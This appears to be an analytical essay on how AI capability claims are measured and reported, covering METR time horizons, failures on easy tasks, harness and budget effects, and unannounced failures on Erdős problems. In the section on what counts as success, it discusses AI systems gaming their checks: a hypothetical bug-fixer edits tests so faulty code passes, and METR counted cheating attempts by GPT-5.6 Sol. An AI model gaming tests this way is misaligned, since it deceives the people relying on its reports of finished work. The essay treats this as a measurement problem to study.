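The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. Suppose that a task consists of many small steps and the system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as the quantity of a radioactive material does:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Something METR had noticed makes this plausible. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. From a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes, well above the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR reported. The two models give these success rates:

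| Task length in human time | METR's logistic curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% | 99.7% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 96% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 24% | 6% |

The logistic curve is lower for short tasks and higher for long ones. This may be because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an AI system. Suppose that the system's success rate halves with every 4 hours of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 64 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be about 92% at one hour, 78% at 3 hours 6 minutes, 45% at 16 hours and 25% at 64 hours. This is close to METR's curve, even though the chance of failure per hour is constant within each group.

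The reported figures don't rule out the simple form of Ord's model either. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the true value were 9.6 hours, Ord's model would give an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 6 minutes.

### Why "it can do 16-hour tasks" is wrong

On METR's curve, a system that "can do 16-hour tasks" fails at them half of the time, though a reader who hears that phrase will probably assume that it usually succeeds. For someone who needs a 99% success rate, the same curve gives a task length of about four minutes.

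The 16 hours are the time a person needs, not the time the system works. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also not the length of the longest task a system has managed, since a system could complete one 40-hour task by luck and still have a short horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless describes it at one point as based on "the longest task that the model can complete".

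The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so not every 16-hour task has an even chance of success. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This puts GPT-5 between System A, which always solved the same half of its instances, and System B, which had a 50% chance on each.

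METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a system could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what someone has already tried.

### Few long tasks and doubtful tails

Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours, so Mythos Preview's results on a handful of tasks can change its estimated horizon a lot. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The figure of 24% at 64 hours comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

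METR had already tried to correct this in its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best systems were already solving most of its tasks.

The other end of the curve is uncertain too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds equally to AI difficulty. He found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though outside that range the relationship was close to what METR assumes. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though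 both are tenfold. The four-minute figure for 99% is also doubtful, because four-minute and 30-minute tasks seem to be about equally hard for AI systems in general.

A small change in the inputs has a similar effect. Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours. Using that figure instead of 3 hours 6 minutes raises the estimated success rate on a one-hour task only from 91% to 94%, but it more than doubles the task length at which the system succeeds 99% of the time, from about 4 minutes to about 10.

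### The critics and METR's replies

Many users would prefer a horizon at a higher success rate than 50%. METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. Even if a system never failed, METR would need about 300 unrelated tasks to show with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 99%. And if two tasks in every hundred were impossible, no system could reach 99%. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That helps someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but an employer deciding which work to hand over needs to know how long the horizon is at the higher success rate.

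Other critics doubt METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer who used AI for nearly all the code in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only successful human attempts. People who fail might have needed much longer, so leaving them out makes tasks seem shorter. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the estimates were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, which would put Mythos Preview's anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

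METR thinks its task times are probably too long in one respect, because the people it pays are new to each task, while an employee already knows the project and its history. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor.

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. METR also expects horizons in different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across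 Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's ordinary programs, and found similar growth in horizons but very different lengths.

Records from inside AI companies suggest that AI succeeds much less often on real work than on test tasks of similar length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By comparison, METR's curve for the early Mythos Preview gives about 80% at three hours and 70% at six. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

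Naam estimates that METR's scale would predict 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He extrapolates these predictions from the systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the gap comes from differences in the human times, since a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders METR pays. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. The untidiness of real work is a likely cause of the remaining gap, but Naam's comparison can't separate its effect from errors in his extrapolation.

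OpenAI's figures also support the ADeLe Team's view that time alone is a crude measure of difficulty. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting the training and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A claim about "four-hour research tasks" would combine all three kinds of task.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results from METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A person's working time would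 be a poor guide to the difficulty of that task, which lies mostly in deciding what is worth measuring.

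## Does success on hard tasks carry over to easier and similar ones?

When a person solves a hard problem, we usually assume they can also solve easier ones. An employer who has watched a programmer fix a difficult bug won't ask her to prove she can correct a misspelt variable name. The difficulty curves that METR and others fit to AI systems build in the same assumption, since they only fall as tasks get harder. If the assumption holds, the bug-fixing company can test its system on hard bugs and trust it with the rest. Otherwise, a success on a hard bug supports neither the typical nor the universal reading of "it can fix bugs".

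### Mistakes on easy tasks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence against the assumption. Lexin Zhou, who later led the work on ADeLe, and his colleagues tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city near another city, answering science questions and rearranging information, such as sorting a patient's drugs alphabetically.

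For each kind of task, the researchers chose a feature that makes it harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They asked people how likely a person was to fail, and used the answers to put all five tasks on one scale from 0 to 100. They gave every model each task in 15 wordings.

Success rates fell as tasks got harder for humans, so human difficulty was a useful guide. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. The one clear exception was GPT-4's almost perfect record on science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached a 60% success rate even on the easiest instances. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard instances. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail on "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

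The newer models also gave wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer, which makes the limits of a model's ability harder to see. People asked to check the outputs often accepted wrong answers. They were reliable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

These models are now old, and none of them used tools or reasoned at length, as later models do. Zhou and colleagues afterwards collected examples of the same faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models. These examples show that the faults persisted, but not how common they were.

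### An easy problem inside a hard one

Averages at each level of difficulty don't show whether a model that solves a particular hard problem can also solve an easier version of it. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of problems. In one pair, the easy problem asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. The obvious way to solve the hard problem is to work out the number of bedrooms first, which is the answer to the easy one.

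They then estimated the chance that a model solves the easy problem in a pair, given that it has solved the hard one:

| Model and subject | Hard problems solved | Easy problems solved | Easy problem solved, given success on the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
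| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 4.7% | 34.3% | 57.9% |

In every case, a model that solved the hard problem was more likely to solve the easy one. The weak Llama model became much more likely to succeed, but its success was still far from certain. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2% across the three subjects, and in mathematics its chance of solving the easy problem after solving the hard one was barely higher than its usual success rate on easy problems.

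A model can score below 100% on easy problems without having a blind spot. If it made a random slip on 4% of its attempts at every problem, it would score 96%. A company would handle random slips by running the model again, but that wouldn't fix a blind spot.

### Newer models

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, looked for blind spots by making famous puzzles trivial. One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? With these numbers they can't, and the proof takes some thought. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so that every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. They did the same kind of thing to 97 puzzles, with these results:

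| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 points |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 points |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 points |

All five models did better on the harder puzzles, but the gap was much smaller for the newer models. In a second comparison, on 64 of the puzzles, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the trivial versions. These scores are inconsistent with the first comparison. Even if o3 had solved all 33 of the other originals, 73% on the 64 would give it about 82% overall, not the 87.6% in the first comparison. The second comparison must have used different runs or different marking, so it is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

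Memory of the original puzzles explains much of the failure. Of o1's 97 answers to the trivial versions, 22 were wrong and gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. When the researchers kept the logic of a trivial version but changed the story, such as from chameleons to football fans who switch teams, all nine models they tested did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. These results show that a model can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one that looks like it, but they are weak evidence of how often o3 fails on easy problems in general, because the puzzles were chosen for being well known.

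Malek and colleagues also tested tasks that are long but simple at every step, such as working out whether a logical formula is true. In one set of tests with four answer options, o1 got every short formula right but only 35% of the longest. They regard the long formulas as more tedious, not more difficult. But if difficulty is measured by how long a task takes a person, longer formulas are harder, and o1 would be expected to do worse on them. Whether o1 failed at an easy task therefore depends on how difficulty is measured.

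A test from August 2026 suggests that newer models still have this problem. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 11,586 physics problems from the training materials of students who had won prizes in competitions. Most of the models did worse on medium problems than on hard ones, and for four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was more than 10 points. Grok 4.2, which had the best overall score at 33.7%, was one of only three models whose success rate fell steadily from easy to hard problems. The human scores, which came from 15 prize-winning students, also fell steadily.

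Xu and colleagues think developers have trained their models specifically on Olympiad problems, which would help more with hard problems than with everyday practice problems of medium difficulty. This fits the results, but faulty difficulty labels could also explain them. Experts rated unlabeled problems partly by the length of the solution and by how much text a language model needed to answer them, so some long but routine problems may count as hard.

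By contrast, *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found that accuracy generally fell as problems got harder. But all the models except two versions of Gemini scored below 60% even on the easiest proofs. So a model can do better on easier problems and still be unreliable on them.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several forms of this "jagged" performance, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on some tests and models becoming less accurate when they reason for longer. It describes systematic study of the subject as still at an early stage.

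### The same question in other words

A test normally uses one wording for each question, but users may ask the same question in many ways. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven small open models on questions from eight kinds of task and on 20 rewordings of each question. For example, "Which word has more letters, 'fit' or 'rice'?" might become a question about which word is longer. On some tasks, a model's average score over the rewordings differed from its score on the original wording by up to 15 points. Even on the same task, the original wording gave some models a higher score than their average and others a lower one. On one task, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but the larger models did better on average over the rewordings.

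A preliminary test on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found differences of roughly 0 to 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat larger ones for hard science questions. Both models are well behind current ones, so these figures can't be applied to a system such as GPT-6 Astra.

Jo and Wilson also report that results on a single question varied by 10 to 50 points across rewordings. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because they appear to have run each rewording only once. On their measure, a model that succeeded at random half the time, whatever the wording, would vary by 50 points.

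It can also be hard to tell whether two wordings are equivalent. In Jo and Wilson's example of a rhyming task, the original question offers "beer" or "wear" as a rhyme for "declare". The rewording offers "bear" or "wear", which both rhyme with it. This may be only a misprint, since people checked the rewordings, but a model marked wrong for answering "bear" would still have chosen a word that rhymes.

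Jo and Wilson mainly argue that no score measures ability without some theory of what ability is. They analysed the results with four theories, all of which accounted for the effect of rewording questions. The simplest uses the average success rate. Item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together, gives more credit for harder questions. One Qwen model had the same average success rate at sorting words into categories and at spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The other two theories estimate separate skills. The models scored markedly higher on social reasoning under one than under the other, because it could attribute poor film recommendations to a lack of general knowledge.

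All four theories assume that the effects of wording cancel out over the natural ways of asking a question. Nobody knows exactly what those ways are. Suppose the bug-fixing system fixes 90% of bugs when the report is in full sentences and 60% when the same facts are in rough notes. Its overall success rate is 84% if four reports in five are in full sentences, and 66% if only one in five is. An evaluator has to choose the mixture before reporting a single success rate.

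Translation is a stronger test of the same kind. Xu and colleagues asked each physics question in Chinese and English, and almost every model did better in English. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also used two languages and found no detectable difference between them, but the models' scores were close to perfect, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### From test questions to a field

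People often extend a result well beyond reworded questions, for example by concluding that a model reasons like a scientist because it does well on hard science questions. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

The guide distinguishes between a criterion, which a test can measure directly, and a construct, which it can't. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. A model that does sums accurately may be usable as a calculator, but its accuracy is poor evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but GPQA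 doesn't test other skills a scientist needs, such as choosing a question worth asking, designing an experiment and noticing when the results make no sense.

Such a score is still some evidence for the claim, because someone who couldn't answer any of the questions would probably make a poor scientist. The claim becomes more plausible if the model also does well on tests of the parts of a scientist's work that the questions leave out. But models can fail such tests, as they did when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations.

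In the medical genetics study, the five models did as well on new questions written by experts for the study as on published ones. This supports the claim that they can answer structured questions in the subject, and makes it less likely that they had merely memorised the answers. Their mistakes clustered in questions about probability and about knowledge that is still changing. Both matter in a clinic, where a counsellor may have to work out a family's risk, and the study warns against treating the scores as evidence of clinical reliability.

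### What would justify "typically" or "always"?

The company can test directly whether a system typically fixes ordinary bugs, rather than assume that success carries over from hard ones. It can define the ordinary bugs it cares about, such as all those its customers reported last year, and draw some at random. It should keep the customers' own wording, so that the sample includes the usual mix of clear and confusing reports. If the system fixes 42 of 60 such bugs on the first attempt, the 95% interval for its average success rate runs from about 58% to 82%. This is good evidence that the system fixes more than half of such bugs on the first attempt, but fewer than nine in ten.

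The company also has to test easy bugs, even if doing so seems a waste of time. A perfect score on a few of them doesn't show that the system always fixes easy bugs. With its 98% success rate, the system would fix all 20 easy bugs on the first attempt about two times in three.

No sample can establish "always", because an untested instance might be the exception. A tester can avoid this problem by making the task small enough to test in full. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a tester can check every sum. If the wording and the model are fixed and the output never varies, a perfect score justifies "always" for those sums. But there are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits, which is too many to test. If the output does vary, a perfect score doesn't justify "always" even for the small task. A system that failed each sum once in 100,000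 attempts on average would still have about a 90% chance of getting all 10,000 right in one pass.

The other way is proof. An engineer may be able to prove that a short conventional program adds correctly, but proving that a large language model will always fix a bug is much harder. It is easier to guarantee that a system never returns a wrong answer. If a system shows users only the proofs that Lean accepts, every proof they see is valid, as long as Lean works correctly. This doesn't guarantee that the system will find a proof.

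### Are people any more consistent?

People make careless mistakes too. Mathematicians get sums wrong, and someone who knows the chameleon puzzle well might not notice that one number has changed. If we still say that those mathematicians can add, it seems unfair to hold failures on easy tasks against an AI system.

The studies above don't resolve this objection. Yang and colleagues put human consistency at 100% in theory, but they leave out carelessness, which is the point in dispute. Xu and colleagues tested people, but on problems from the kind of material that such students train with, and they acknowledge that familiarity may have affected the scores.

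*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) accepts that people are imperfect too, but describes AI's flaws as often "local" and "opaque", meaning that a small change to a request can turn success into failure and users can't easily tell in advance when this will happen. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. On this view, a person's mistakes do less damage because colleagues have a fair idea of where to expect them.

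A fair comparison would use people and AI systems with the same success rate on hard problems. Researchers would give each of them new pairs of hard and easy problems like Yang and colleagues', in several wordings. They would include enough similar pairs to distinguish random slips from consistent weaknesses, and count how often each person or system solved the hard problem in a pair but failed the easy one. They would also show other people the results on the hard problems and ask them to predict the failures on the easy ones.

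If people and AI systems failed equally often and equally predictably, the objection would be right, and success on a hard task would justify the same trust in either. If AI failures were as common as human ones but harder to predict, a company could still say that its system typically fixes easy bugs. But it would have to test the system on easy bugs first, because it couldn't use success on hard bugs to predict where the system would make mistakes.

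## Which conditions and failures must a claim disclose?

A system that fixes one bug may fail on a similar one, or on the same bug under different conditions. In July 2025, the month OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating capability as "a singular quantity". He wrote that what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results.

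He made the point with the human contestants. Each country sends six students, who have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, alone and with only pen and paper. Tao imagined changing these rules one at a time, and each of his changes has a rough counterpart in AI testing:

| Change to the Olympiad | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Students get several days for each problem | A larger computing budget |
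| The team leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | Prompts or translations prepared by experts |
| Students may use calculators, textbooks, proof assistants or the internet | Tools and search |
| All six work on the same problem together | Many copies of a model sharing their progress |
| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from dead ends | Human guidance during the run |
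| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Choosing one output from many |
| If no solution is good enough, the team withdraws and nobody hears that it took part | Unreported failures |

The students still write every solution, but Tao thought a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the other rules.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the comparison in full in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), accepts Tao's objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing models. He argues that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of these advantages. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models did something remarkable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how often they would do it again, or at what price.

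Both companies disclosed some of their conditions. OpenAI said its model had the same two sessions as the students, with no tools or internet, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. Google said it gave its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and let it explore several solutions at once. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score. But according to the Australian newsletter The Sizzle, he said the organisation could not validate the methods, including the computing power used and any human involvement.

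### The set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games whose players must work out the rules and the aim for themselves. A program called a harness connects the model to the game. It shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much it remembers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark published results from two harnesses on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a private set of games:

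| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These percentages compare the model's performance with a human baseline that accounts for how many moves people need, so they are not success rates. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The Provider Adapter run also cost less at every level of effort, at about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

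The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that turning on both features raised the older model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, Sol had to work out the game again at every move.

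OpenAI thinks testers should use the settings that customers get. ARC Prize wants to test every company's models with the same minimal harness so that the comparison is fair, and it now publishes scores from both setups. Either choice is reasonable, but anyone making a claim has to say which one they used.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol on that harness was about 55 points, and the other 37 points in the popular comparison came from also changing the harness. The claim that Astra does much better when it reasons for longer likewise holds only for the standard harness, because on the Provider Adapter the effort setting changed its score by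 about three points.

### What counted as a success

Suppose the bug-fixing system makes 100 attempts. It fixes the bug in 40, fails in 30, and in the other 30 edits the automatic tests so that the faulty program passes. Its success rate is 40% if the company counts the cheating as failure, 57% if it discards those attempts, and 70% if it accepts any program that passes.

METR met this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. METR (2026) published three estimates:

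| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure is the most useful to an employer, who gets nothing from a cheated task. The second comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which discards outputs that were not real attempts at the task, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The third combines skill at the tasks with skill at getting round the scoring, which an employer doesn't want but a security tester might find useful to know about. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, so anyone who quotes one should say which it is and repeat that warning.

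In mathematics, the success criterion includes the exact statement the system proved. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) sets out the limits of several well-known AI results, including a claimed result on whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. That result covers only the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, a condition that the statement "AI has solved Navier–Stokes" omits.

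### Budget and number of attempts

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a result that shows how much a score depends on the budget. Each model had one attempt per problem, which ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247.

Astra also solved a third problem in the same run, a question about sets of whole numbers that Erdős first asked in 1931, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. They had metered Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high. At the real prices, the third solution cost $405 and each failed attempt cost at least $545, so the same run gives two successes with a $300 limit and three with a $500 limit. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a meter that showed too low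 a figure.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the totals:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
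| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 attempts | |

Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, or 7%. Epoch AI says this is not a benchmark score, because some problems got more attempts and money than others. Still, ten successes in ten attempts on problems 74 and 126 make it very unlikely that the two original successes were flukes. The 172 failures suggest that most of the other problems were well beyond the model's ability at these budgets.

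The cost of a successful attempt can be as misleading as the number of successes. A reader who saw only the two solutions in the benchmark run would think Astra solves an open problem for about $230. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000, because the company running the system also pays for the failures. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to solve five problems, or about $44,000 each.

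Some researchers report only the cost of successful runs. *h1* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system, does this to follow earlier work. All 16 of its runs on Erdős problem 125 ended in errors, which the paper rightly counts as failures, but under this convention it reports no cost for the problem. The paper's success rates do include every run.

The fullest disclosure is a curve showing how the score rises with spending. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) describes two ways to reduce the curve to one number. A tester can report the score at which the curve levels off, if it does, or the spending needed to reach a chosen score, if the system ever reaches it.

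### Human help and earlier work

In January 2026, an AI system solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature. People were still involved. The problem's original wording is ambiguous, and a first proof settled a version that may not have been the intended one. After a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, someone gave its answer to Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, and Aristotle proved a stronger version. "Autonomous" is defensible if it means that no person supplied the mathematics, but a reader might take it to mean that nobody chose which version to prove or passed work from one system to another.

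The word "open" can also mislead. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the main database had not marked as solved. This was a useful search of scattered literature, and they described it as one. But if they had asked only for proofs, and the model had reproduced the published arguments without citing them, GPT-5 would have appeared to solve ten open problems.

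Adamczewski and Bloom reduce this risk by using problems with no known solution and cutting off the model's internet access. They also disclose that the model could read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A solution may still combine known techniques in a routine way, and they warn that experts can take a long time to decide how much of it is new.

### Failures that nobody announces

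*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the published version of Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, proposes a template for claims about AI in mathematics: some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality, at some expense and with some level of human supervision. The claim changes depending on what replaces each "some".

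The success rate is usually the hardest figure to supply. Tao complains that most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions, in which "successes are announced and failures are not", and that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat these complaints, calling the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

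This can be very misleading. Suppose a developer runs its system once on each of 600 open problems. Sixty are neglected and fairly easy, and the system has a 15% chance of solving each. The other 540 are hard, and it has a 0.2% chance on each. It should solve about nine easy problems and one hard one, an overall success rate of about 1.7%.

If the developer announces only the ten solutions, readers can't distinguish this system from one that tried 20 problems and solved half. They also can't see that nine of the ten came from the easiest tenth of the list, so a mathematician with a hard problem wouldn't know that the system has only a one in 500 chance of solving it.

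The number of solved problems can also grow while the system stays the same. If the attempts are independent, a second pass over the 590 unsolved problems should solve about nine more. If 100 groups each try all 540 hard problems once, together they should solve about 98, although each group will typically solve only one. The public would hear about the 98 solved problems but not about the more than 53,000 failed attempts.

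In the largest announcement so far, OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026 that addressed 372 open problems (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). Even if all 372 were solved correctly, the success rate could be 93% or under 1%, depending on whether the model tried 400 problems or 40,000. The number of solutions isn't settled either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a Retraction Watch article from two days later, which reported that OpenAI had withdrawn preprints from the release. Anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem needs to know how many it failed to solve, though a mathematician who only wants the solutions may not care about the failures.

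A few projects have published their failures. In January, Tao (2026) praised a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records language models' successes and failures on open problems. Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes mostly among the easiest. With over 600 problems still open, even that rate produced an impressive number of solutions. The figure is now out of date, and it can't be compared directly with Astra's 3% in September, because Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős for their difficulty and importance.

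Even when every attempt is counted, the successes can be interpreted in different ways. Google's AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and Google staff had written in Lean by then, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine and found that they came from seven problems, since some problems have several parts or variants. Only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on the meaning of "density", and the other two remain open. It is therefore accurate to say that the system resolved nine of 353 statements, but not that it solved nine Erdős problems.

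First Proof's second round, which Tao cites as a controlled test, needs similar care. For seven of its ten problems, at least one of four systems received a passing grade, but no single system necessarily solved all seven.

Epoch AI points out that nobody can count every attempt by every hobbyist. But a developer can count its own attempts and publish the list of problems before it starts. Critics have the same duty to report attempts, because a screenshot of an absurd mistake doesn't show how often a system fails unless the person who posted it says how many sensible answers came first.

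### What a single demonstration can show

If a fair claim always required many instances and a full count of failures, no one could make fair claims about the most ambitious things AI systems do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends another kind of evidence. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give a system one long, untidy task, usually in a real setting, and study in detail what it does. They may step in when something unrelated to the task blocks the system.

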